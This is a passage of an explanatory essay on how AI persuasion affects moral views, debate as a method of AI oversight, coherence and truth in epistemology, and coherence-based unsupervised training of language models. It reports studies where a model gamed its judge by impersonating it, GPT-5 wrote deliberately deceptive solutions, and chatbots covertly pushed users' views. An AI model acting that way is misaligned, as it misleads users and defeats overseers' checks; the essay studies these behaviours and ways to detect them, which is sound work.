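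These estimates cover only the part of the effect that passes through the duty score. They also assume that nothing else explains why people with high duty scores disliked the policies. The experiment could not guarantee this, because it assigned people to models at random but not to duty scores. The pattern would also be odd if people had absorbed a principle, because someone newly convinced that killing is wrong has a reason to oppose the death penalty but not gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that thinking about duties makes people wary of taking part in any change that might be wrong, which would explain why they turned against policies from both left and right.

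### Pushing people in whichever direction they have room to go

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had a chatbot argue against each person's starting view. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. People found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

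Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, which would look just like persuasion here. The neutral conversations can't rule out this explanation, because ratings in that condition started near the middle and had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out, but testing a chatbot that sometimes pushed people away from the midpoint would have been more convincing.

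Effects like these may be much smaller outside experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. So a model that can argue for either side won't necessarily change many minds in ordinary use. But someone who asks it to help her think through a dilemma is having the openly persuasive kind of conversation.

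### What a persuasive argument is worth as evidence

Suppose a reader thinks a moral conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and then hears a persuasive case for it. How far she should move depends on how often she would have heard such a case if the conclusion were false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a persuasive case if true ÷ chance of a persuasive case if false)

If an advocate can make a persuasive case for 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, hearing such a case should raise a listener's confidence in the conclusion from 50% to about 51%. If a less skilled advocate can do so for only 60% of true conclusions and 20% of false ones, hearing a persuasive case from that advocate should raise it from 50% to 75%. The listener would need to hear about twenty independent persuasive cases for the same conclusion from the skilled advocate to become equally confident.

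If either advocate tries and fails to make a persuasive case for the conclusion, her confidence in it should drop to 33%, because both advocates fail twice as often when the conclusion is false. But the skilled advocate hardly ever fails, so she will rarely learn anything this way.

The calculation applies only to a reader who knows nothing about a case except that it is persuasive. She may learn more if she can check its premises. For example, if the argument reminds her of a promise she had forgotten, she has a reason to keep it, even if the advocate could easily have argued the opposite.

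We don't know these percentages for moral conclusions, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured something similar for conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). People named a theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The gap between those two effects is small enough to be chance. So on average, people could infer almost nothing about which side was right from having been persuaded.

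Very large changes of mind were more informative. Arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments in favour moved only 7% that far. A reader who starts at 50% and moves that far will feel at least 90% confident in the side that persuaded her. If we assume the case against is the true side, she should be only about 70% confident. Even 70% may be too high, because people started at 55 on average and so had slightly more room to fall than to rise.

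### Lawyers and their own opinions

A barrister can argue for either party and still have a considered opinion about who should win. Likewise, making a good case for both sides on request doesn't show that a model's own verdict is arbitrary.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, gave four models 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then argued both sides of each question before a weaker model acting as judge. All four were more persuasive when defending their own answer. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which side the model had favoured, it usually rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

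The first result may reflect the judge as much as the debaters. When different models debated the same question simultaneously, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time. If the judge shared the debaters' views, perhaps because of similar training, they would win more often when defending those views even if they argued no better. The second result at least shows that when a model argues well for a conclusion, this is weak evidence that it would reach that conclusion itself.

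The comparison with lawyers also doesn't justify ChatGPT's answers in 2022. Krügel and his co-authors asked it what was right, rather than asking it to argue a case, and its answer changed with the wording. (By 2025 they found that it recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side.) And a lawyer's considered opinion is useful to a client only if the client knows it is not advocacy. A model's user may be unable to tell whether an answer is advocacy, especially if the model tends to agree with whoever is asking.

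### When one side has better arguments

Perhaps a careful reader could still tell the two cases apart, because true conclusions have better arguments available. Costello and colleagues found that this advantage depends on whether the arguer has to be accurate. When they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. Sometimes the model began by defending a theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

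This is the best evidence that quality can separate the two sides, and some of it should apply to ethics. Many moral arguments rely on factual claims, such as whether a punishment deters crime, and a rule against false claims would weaken the side that needs them. But even under this rule, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories somewhat by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Moral advocates can nearly always do that. Pushing the man would save five people, and it would also use him as a means. Both claims are true, and the disagreement is about how much each matters.

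### Debate as a way to find the truth

An advocate gains less by leaving out context if an opponent can supply it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one won. The three researchers assumed that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

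*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave this idea its first strong support with language models as debaters. Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a short story that only the debaters could read.

| Judge | No help | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

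The single advocate argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. More persuasive advocates made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. This fits the calculation about evidence, because one good case is weak evidence if the advocate could have made it for either answer, but a judge who has both cases can compare them.

The debaters in this study could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these checked quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

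Later results without such a tool are less impressive. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, but hearing only one advocate didn't help. Debate can therefore correct mistaken beliefs, though 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Model judges gained little in most tests, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%.

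Cognitive biases can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited such a bias, and about 62% of judges sided with that debater. Judges who mentioned the bias when explaining their decision were no better at resisting it. Those who decided by looking for inconsistencies did better, but there were only eight of them.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model instead of just to check its answers. They rewarded the model for mathematical solutions that a weaker model, the judge, accepted as correct. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell. When they also trained a critic to attack its solutions, accuracy peaked slightly higher (74.7% instead of 72.6%)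 and stayed there. But they had to limit the critic to 150 words, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length.

### From known answers to moral questions

These accuracy experiments all used questions with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may behave differently. One reason comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which reports that debate between models helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics we can check whether the critic is better, but in ethics we would first need to know which answers are right, and the evidence on professional philosophers suggests that even expertise is hard to establish.

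Judges of moral debates also have less to go on besides their own views. Someone judging a debate about a story they haven't read has to rely on the quotations, but almost everyone already has an opinion about pushing a man off a bridge. The judge that picked the same side 85% of the time may have recognised the better case or repeated its own opinion, and there was no answer key to check against.

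Debate should transfer best to moral arguments that contain something a judge can check, such as a false factual claim or a contradiction. Even then, the result depends on the judge. Showing that a husband's authority over his wife would also excuse unequal pay should win a debate today, but it probably would not have persuaded Kant's contemporaries.

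## Whether coherence makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true

Someone judging a moral debate has no known answer to check against, but she may take it as a good sign if all her beliefs about the case fit together. The usual argument for trusting this sign is an analogy with witness testimony. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several fairly unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. We can reasonably believe their shared story, even though we might not believe any one of them alone, because there are so many false stories to tell that two false witnesses would rarely pick the same one by chance.

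### Agreeing witnesses

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the nine others at random. A witness therefore names Smith with probability 0.4 if he is guilty and 0.6/9, or about 0.067, if he is innocent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that Smith is guilty after one witness names him is

(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6/9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.10 = 0.4

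If a second witness independently names Smith, we square the two probabilities of a report:

(0.1 × 0.4²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4² + 0.9 × (0.6/9)²) = 0.016 ÷ 0.020 = 0.8

Now suppose the second witness just repeats what the first one says. Once the first has named Smith, the second is certain to name him too, whether or not he is guilty. Her report multiplies every term by 1, so the answer stays at 0.4. Finally, suppose both witnesses guess at random. Each names Smith with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or innocent:

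(0.1 × 0.1²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.001 ÷ 0.010 = 0.1

That is where we started. So agreement raised the probability only when the witnesses had some credibility of their own and spoke independently.

Witnesses can be partly independent. If the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise reports independently, the probability that the suspect they both name is guilty is 0.47. If she copies a tenth of the time, it is 0.66. Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With a hundred suspects instead of ten, one report still gives a probability of 0.4, but two independent reports that agree give 0.98, because two mistaken witnesses would hardly ever name the same innocent person.

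Lewis thought agreement could only amplify credibility the witnesses already had. In 1985 Laurence BonJour, then a leading defender of the view that coherence is what justifies beliefs, replied that Lewis's own example showed otherwise. He thought that if the witnesses were truly independent, enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only explanation, however little we trusted each witness at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains why Lewis was right on the standard definition of independence, under which each report depends only on whether its own content is true. A report with no credibility of its own is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged.

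BonJour's idea works better if we are unsure what kind of witnesses we have. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses come from a family whose members either all tell the truth (probability 0.1) or all lie (probability 0.9). Each liar names an innocent suspect at random. The probability that a given witness names Smith is 0.1 if he is guilty and also 0.1 if he is innocent (0.9 × 1/9), so one report doesn't change the probability that he is guilty. But if both witnesses name Smith, that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because two liars would probably have named different people.

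The proof against BonJour doesn't cover this family, because one member's honesty is evidence about the other's. *Weak bayesian coherentism* (Huemer, 2007) derives a general condition under which two sources without individual credibility can support each other. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that the proof also fails when witnesses agree on incidental details.

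Michael Huemer published the first proof against BonJour in 1997 but later changed his mind. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* defends the view that coherence can justify beliefs that have no justification of their own. Huemer counts a report as having no credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged when the other witness fails to back it up. If agreement raises that probability, a single report must also raise it slightly, but only because the other witness might agree.

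### A better story that is less likely to be true

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, retells their detective story. A detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several witnesses who say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then the detective finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Her beliefs now fit together much better, but adding a belief that could be false can't raise the probability that all her beliefs are true, and normally lowers it.

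Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts Klein and Warfield's proof, but unlike most people in this debate, he does not measure the link with truth by the probability that the whole set is true. Learning about the twin can still make Dunnit's guilt more likely.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied differently in 2002. Klein and Warfield compare how probable the two sets are in themselves, but the detective has evidence for each belief. Bovens and Olsson therefore argue that we should compare the probability of each set given the reports in its favour.

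A simpler case shows how much difference this makes. A zoo has 1,000 animals: 480 birds that can fly, 10 ostriches, 10 penguins, 10 bats and 490 other animals that can't fly. Jane says that one of them, Tweety, is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. Only the ostriches and penguins fit both claims, so the probability that both are true starts at 2%. Rick then says that Tweety is a penguin, and the probability that all three claims are true starts at 1%.

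Suppose each person is ten times as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. To account for the reports, we give each animal a weight of 1 and divide it by ten for each claim the animal doesn't fit. The probability that Jane's and Carl's claims are both true is then 20 ÷ (20 + 97 + 0.1), or 17%. With Rick's report, the probability that all three claims are true is 10 ÷ (10 + 1 + 9.7 + 0.01), or 48%. The larger set started out half as probable as the pair but ends up almost three times as probable.

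This reply depends on Rick's testimony. If he says nothing, and we suppose that Tweety is a penguin just to reconcile Jane's claim with Carl's, the three claims together have a probability of only 8.5%. Similarly, if the only reason to believe the moral exception for the pilot is that it reconciles his case with the others, adding it makes the whole view less likely to be true.

### Measuring coherence

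To ask whether more coherent beliefs are more probable, we need a way to compare how coherent they are. Tomoji Shogenji proposed this measure in 1999:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

One measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two claims, the result is 1 if they have no bearing on each other, more than 1 if each makes the other more likely, and less than 1 if each makes the other less likely. Olsson and David Glass independently proposed measuring overlap instead, by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

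If two witnesses both name Smith from among ten suspects, Shogenji's measure is 10 and the overlap is 1. If both say only that Smith, Jones or Brown did it, Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3 but the overlap stays at 1. Olsson suggests that Shogenji's measure captures how striking an agreement is, while the overlap captures how complete it is.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine these ideas by dividing the actual overlap by the overlap the claims would have if they were unrelated. The three measures give these results for the zoo:

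| Measure | Tweety is a bird and can't fly | Tweety is also a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| Overlap | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Hartmann and Trpin | 0.06 | 3.0 |

Most people would say the claim about the penguin makes the story more coherent, but it can't raise the story's score on the simple overlap measure, because adding a claim never increases the overlap.

All these measures need probabilities, which are awkward to use in ethics. Many philosophers think that a basic moral principle is true in every possible world if it is true at all. Its objective probability would then be 1 or 0, and Shogenji's measure could never rise above 1. We could use degrees of confidence instead, but Olsson points out that, on one influential view, a person who fully believes something is certain of it. The degrees of confidence would then have to belong to someone else assessing her beliefs.

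### Two impossibility results

No measure of this kind can do everything its defenders would like. In 2003 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that a more coherent set of beliefs is not always more probable, even in favourable conditions. As Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, explain, the proof assumes that:

1. Each source responds only to whether its own claim is true.
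2. All the sources are equally reliable, and better than guesswork.
3. Coherence depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are.
4. For any two sets of claims, one is more coherent or they are equally coherent.

Take three claims, each with its own source. Let a0 be the prior probability that none of them is false, a1 that exactly one is false, and so on. Let x be the probability that a source asserts its claim if the claim is false, divided by the probability that it asserts the claim if it is true. A low x means that the sources are good, and an x of 1 means that they are worthless. Once all three sources have spoken, the probability that all three claims are true is

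a0 ÷ (a0 + a1x + a2x² + a3x³)

This is the rule we used for the zoo, where x was 0.1. Now compare two sets, A and B:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, if x = 0.9 | All true, if x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.1% | 71.2% |
| Set B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 11.7% | 73.5% |

With poor sources, A is more probable than B, because the reports are the strongest evidence against all three claims being false, and half of A's prior probability was on that possibility. With good sources, B is more probable. Even one false claim would then make the reports surprising, so A's higher prior probability of exactly one false claim matters more. The ranking reverses at x = 0.2.

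So whichever set we call more coherent is sometimes the less probable one, even though both sets started with the same probability of being entirely true and have equally reliable sources. Calling the sets equally coherent doesn't help, because they should then be equally probable.

Olsson proved a different result in 2005. He uses only two independent witnesses, who say exactly the same thing. We are unsure how reliable they are, and their agreement may change our estimate of their reliability. He keeps their initial probability of being reliable fixed and varies the prior probability of what they say.

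For example, suppose each witness either saw the crime or guesses at random. If each has a 10% chance of having seen it, two witnesses who name the same person are right 33% of the time when there are ten suspects and 60% of the time when there are two. If each has a 50% chance, they are right 93% of the time with ten suspects and 90% with two. Shogenji's measure always rates agreement among ten suspects as more coherent, so it ranks the two cases wrongly when the witnesses are probably guessing. A measure that favoured two suspects would rank them wrongly when the witnesses are more trustworthy. Olsson's proof applies to any measure that distinguishes between cases of full agreement, so it does not cover the overlap measure, which scores them all the same. Huemer's *Against Coherence* (2006) reviews the book containing this result and reports its conclusion that greater coherence does not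 in general make truth more likely, even with everything else equal.

### How much the results rule out

Both theorems are less damaging than they sound, because they show only that exceptions exist. In the comparison between A and B, the wrong choice is worse by at most a couple of percentage points at the two values of x in the table. Bovens and Hartmann think their weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Without it, we can say that neither A nor B is more coherent and still rank many other pairs.

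Other philosophers, including Jonah Schupbach, dispute what "everything else equal" should cover. The claims in set B had an average prior probability of 50%, compared with 37% in set A, so one could object that B had an unfair advantage. If we also keep this average fixed, which set is more probable no longer depends on how good the sources are when each set has three claims. With four claims the problem returns, and we would have to keep something else fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that continuing to add conditions may end up making coherence a sign of truth by definition.

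Huemer questions the definition of independence and the assumption that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims. Olsson, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks we would lose too much by giving up either, because the example of the agreeing witnesses made coherence seem important in the first place.

One can also accept the theorems and claim only a weaker link between coherence and truth. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that, by almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti connected overlap with indirect confirmation, in which evidence for one claim also supports others that cohere with it. William Roche showed that assuming a set is coherent makes each of its members at least slightly more probable, though he admits that this should give little comfort.

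Hartmann and Trpin tested whether coherence can distinguish sets of claims that are entirely true from sets that contain a falsehood. They randomly generated sets of two to seven claims and scored them with four overlap measures, including their own. All four did better than chance, and with larger sets their own measure was one of the two best. They also gave each claim, true or false, a true piece of evidence that made it more probable, because a fairy tale can be very coherent without being true. The results are therefore encouraging for claims that already have some connection to the truth, but whether moral judgments have such a connection is disputed.

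### One mind as several witnesses

A person who has reached reflective equilibrium is in some ways like a jury that has heard several witnesses agree. Her judgments about the surgeon and the pilot and her principle about killing all support the same view. But all three come from her own mind, and she has adjusted them to agree.

Lewis saw that this kind of agreement is worthless as evidence. His examples were a novelist inventing a plot and a theorist who gets carried away and devises an elaborate hypothesis to fit. If such agreement did count as evidence, he noted, unreliable witnesses would serve the truth if they met and "fudged their stories into agreement". A reasoner who will accept any exception that restores the fit is like the witness who copies. Her principle was certain to agree with her verdict about the pilot, whether that verdict was right or wrong. The principle therefore adds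 nothing to whatever support the verdict already had, like the single report that gave 0.4.

Changing a verdict can be more misleading than fitting a principle. Suppose one witness names Smith and another names Jones, so that the probability of guilt is 30% for Smith, 30% for Jones and 5% for each of the other eight suspects. If the second witness then switches to Smith just to agree with the first, a jury that doesn't know about the switch will put the probability that Smith is guilty at 80%, when the evidence supports only 30%. A moral reasoner whose principle and verdict conflict may have to choose between them, and it is reasonable to do so. But she would be wrong to forget the conflict and treat the resulting agreement as evidence for her beliefs. The coherence shifts that Holyoak and Simon found suggest that people often make such adjustments without noticing.

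Most people, however, do not choose principles solely to fit their judgments about cases. Someone may have found a principle plausible before she thought about any of the cases, in which case its plausibility is evidence partly independent of her judgments about them. Someone who accepts only simple principles is also not just fitting principles to her judgments, because she may find that no simple principle fits them.

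Other people's judgments are usually more independent than a second judgment of one's own. But people who learned their morality from the same parents, teachers and books are partly copying from a common source. Moral questions also tend to have only two answers, permissible or wrong, so mistaken people often agree by chance. If two independent judges are each right 60% of the time about a question with two equally likely answers, an answer they agree on is only 69% likely to be correct.

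Reasoners also use coherence to decide which evidence to keep, as when they dismiss a verdict as a mistake because it conflicts with their other beliefs. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated something similar with agents learning the probabilities of events such as rain and wet grass. Some agents accepted all the evidence they received, while others rejected any batch that would make their beliefs less coherent.

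When much of the evidence contained random errors and agents started with fairly accurate beliefs, those who rejected such evidence ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who did not. When the evidence was mostly sound, rejecting some of it improved accuracy little, and it made agents who had started with inaccurate beliefs slightly less accurate. When some of the evidence was biased in one direction, rejecting evidence that did not fit made almost no difference at best and otherwise made beliefs less accurate. In some runs, the beliefs of agents who rejected it became less accurate over time while those of the other agents became more accurate.

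The simulations weren't about ethics, but they suggest when it is reasonable to dismiss a verdict for not fitting a person's other beliefs. A tired or distracted reasoner may make random mistakes, which the rest of her beliefs can help her catch. But if her whole society shares a bias, the verdict that doesn't fit may be the right one. A neighbour of Kant's who felt uneasy about a husband's authority over his wife could have made his beliefs more coherent by dismissing the feeling.

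The comparison with witnesses assumes that the moral truth, like the culprit's guilt, does not depend on what anyone concludes, which constructivists deny.

### Judgments with some credibility of their own

Defenders of coherence can reply that moral judgments have some credibility before we check how well they fit together. Most influential theories of coherence give some beliefs initial credibility of this kind. The philosopher Paul Thagard, for example, treats reports of observations as somewhat acceptable in themselves, then looks for the most coherent way to accept some claims and reject others. In ethics, considered judgments could serve as the observations, since Rawls's conditions for them are ones we would want a witness to meet.

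Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, argues that this is compatible with the idea that justification comes from coherence, because a belief's credibility is different from its justification. A belief has individual credibility if it is more likely to be true given that someone holds it. A coherentist can accept that many beliefs are credible in this way and still say that a person is justified in holding one only if her other beliefs support it. So a child's judgment that cruelty is wrong may be a reliable sign of the truth before she can give any reason for it.

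This is a good reply to the charge that coherence creates support out of nothing, but it makes the case for coherence depend on whether moral judgments are credible. Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think they are. If our judgments were like random guesses, their agreement would not change the probability that they are true, and if they tended to be wrong, agreement would lower it. For example, if two independent witnesses who name the culprit only 5% of the time, less often than by guessing, both named Smith, the probability that he is guilty would fall from 10% to about 2%.

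Agreement between moral judgments can count as evidence even if we aren't sure the judgments are credible. In the family example, we thought the witnesses were probably liars, yet their agreement made it much more likely that they were honest. Similarly, someone who thinks moral judgment has only a modest chance of being reliable could become more confident in it if people with very different upbringings kept reaching the same verdicts. But this works only if mistaken people would have reached different verdicts. Two liars who had agreed on a name beforehand would have been as convincing as two honest witnesses.

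Initial credibility therefore can't make up for a lack of independence. In the first example, the witness who copied was repeating a fairly credible report, yet the probability stayed at 0.4. Calm and informed judgments can give a moral view some initial credibility, but a principle fitted to those judgments does not strengthen them. Additional support would have to come from something the reasoner did not adjust to fit them, which is why Daniels required background theories to have independent support.

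Disagreement shows that there is an error even when the sources are not independent. If one witness says that only Smith committed the crime and another says that only Jones did, at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, a reasoner whose principle contradicts one of her verdicts knows that she has made a mistake somewhere, even if both came from the same upbringing.

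## What happens when language models are optimized for coherence

Language models have often become more accurate when researchers had them make their own answers more consistent, without showing them any correct answers. Yet the reasoning about witnesses suggests that someone who does roughly the same thing, adjusting her own answers until they agree, learns nothing from the agreement.

Optimizing for coherence could make a model more accurate because correct answers to related questions support one another, while mistakes tend to conflict with them and with each other. A model that has learned how answers bear on one another can use its more confident answers to correct the rest. It also can't add an exception whenever two answers conflict, because training has already fixed the probability it assigns to each combination.

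In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence can expose deliberate falsehoods. They had GPT-5 solve groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, sometimes honestly and sometimes with instructions to be wrong but convincing. When a far weaker model scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probability. Qiu and colleagues then used the same model's probabilities to calculate the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence measure for each group, and the honest groups scored higher. Their explanation is that a deceptive solution fits badly with solutions to related problems because it has to avoid truths that would expose it. The result is encouraging, though a model that planned all five deceptive solutions together might have scored better.

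### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. They start with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and a list of claims without answers. A program then searches for the true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

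The first term, which they call mutual predictability, is high when the model could have guessed each label from the rest. The number α sets how much this counts compared with avoiding contradictions. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the claims already labelled.
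3. Remove any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent labels that score best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, usually undo the change, and do so more strictly as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty. The other two make the same comparisons between writing correct code and cheating on the tests that check it. Ruling out contradictions leaves four ways to label the claims. Mutual predictability counts against the two mixed labellings, such as calling both honesty and cheating harmless. The remaining two favour either honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. Both are coherent, and the model selects the first only because it has learned from text what "harmless" means.

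They compared models trained on these labels with models trained on external labels. The last column shows results for an earlier method, which searches inside the model for a direction that gives contradictory statements opposite, confident answers.

| Task | Outside labels | Internal coherence maximization | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
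| Telling truths from common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The outside labels were correct, except in the third row, where each label came from one person and the answer key was the majority view of four people. People guessed the blogger's sex correctly only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

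The method did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. Nothing the model had learned about poetry favored poems that mention the sun. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search also tended to give every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. This happened almost every time the task was to compare replies.

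Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much of the improvement did not depend on coherence. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correct ones, probably because the examples made the task clearer. Adding repeated self-labelling and a consistency rule raised this to between 83% and 100%. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task relied on the answer key, since it forced answers to share a label whenever the key gave them the same one. A model that correctly labelled one obvious falsehood could therefore get several others right automatically.

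They also had trouble reproducing the original results, even after confirming the settings with Wen's team. On the task of choosing between replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

A model can also find a real pattern that has nothing to do with truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods, including a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less compute. The tests used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. This sorting was coherent because labels based on political leaning predict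 one another very well.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers, one for each question, as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives all of them:

coherence = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + … = log₂ P(all the answers)

Their example has two questions, about which sauce someone puts on burgers and which they dip fries in. The model gives the possible pairs of answers these probabilities:

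| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mustard is more probable than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 versus 0.3), and ketchup is more probable than mayonnaise on fries. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a joint probability of 0.175, so its coherence is log₂ 0.175, or −2.51. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74. The most coherent pair therefore contains neither of the most popular named condiments.

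The example also shows that more coherent answers can be less accurate on average, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Someone who guesses mayonnaise twice has a 30% chance of getting both answers right, compared with 17.5% for someone who guesses mustard and ketchup. But the mayonnaise guesser gets an average of only 0.6 answers right, while the other gets 0.7.

Reversing the sign of a set's coherence gives roughly the number of bits needed to write the set down in a code suited to the model, here 1.74 for the mayonnaise pair and 2.51 for the other. Maximizing coherence therefore favors simple sets of answers, and the pretrained model determines which sets count as simple. The philosophers' impossibility results don't threaten this definition, because it ranks sets by the probability the model assigns them, so what matters is whether those probabilities deserve any trust.

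Qiu and colleagues' guarantee of accuracy depends on the same thing. Suppose we have *N* correct answers to learn from, and we choose the full set of answers that best balances agreement with those against description length. At 95% confidence, their formula comes to about

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4*B* + 11.5) ÷ *N*)

where *B* is the number of bits the model needs to describe the correct answers to all the questions. With 10,000 known answers, the formula guarantees an accuracy of 80% if *B* is 100 but only 37% if *B* is 1,000. If *B* is 2,500, it guarantees nothing. A model that finds the truth surprising therefore gives us no assurance, however coherent its answers are.

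They also prove that the best worst-case guarantee of this kind comes from the model whose probabilities are closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that in practice this is a pretrained model. They acknowledge that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may still do worse than others in typical cases, and that the guarantee assumes some known answers, whereas their main experiment used none. They only conjecture that optimizing coherence alone achieves much the same thing.

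In that experiment, a small model with a billion parameters answered 100 school math questions. In each of 40 rounds, it saw 25 of its current answers as examples and answered the other 75 questions again. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 questions outside the process, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The average of each run's best round was 45.9%, but identifying that round required the answer key, and the best of 40 noisy scores overstates any method's accuracy. The model's developer reports 44.4% under different conditions, so the process may mostly have recovered an ability that the original prompt failed to bring out.

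### Coherent but poor answers

In preliminary runs, the model generated each new answer based only on its current answers. The results varied widely between runs and sometimes collapsed. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search got stuck in narrow sets of answers that were highly coherent but mostly wrong. They then drew each new answer, with equal probability, from either the model influenced by its current answers or the model as it was at the start. This made collapses rarer. A person might similarly avoid talking herself into a strange theory by going back to her first reactions.

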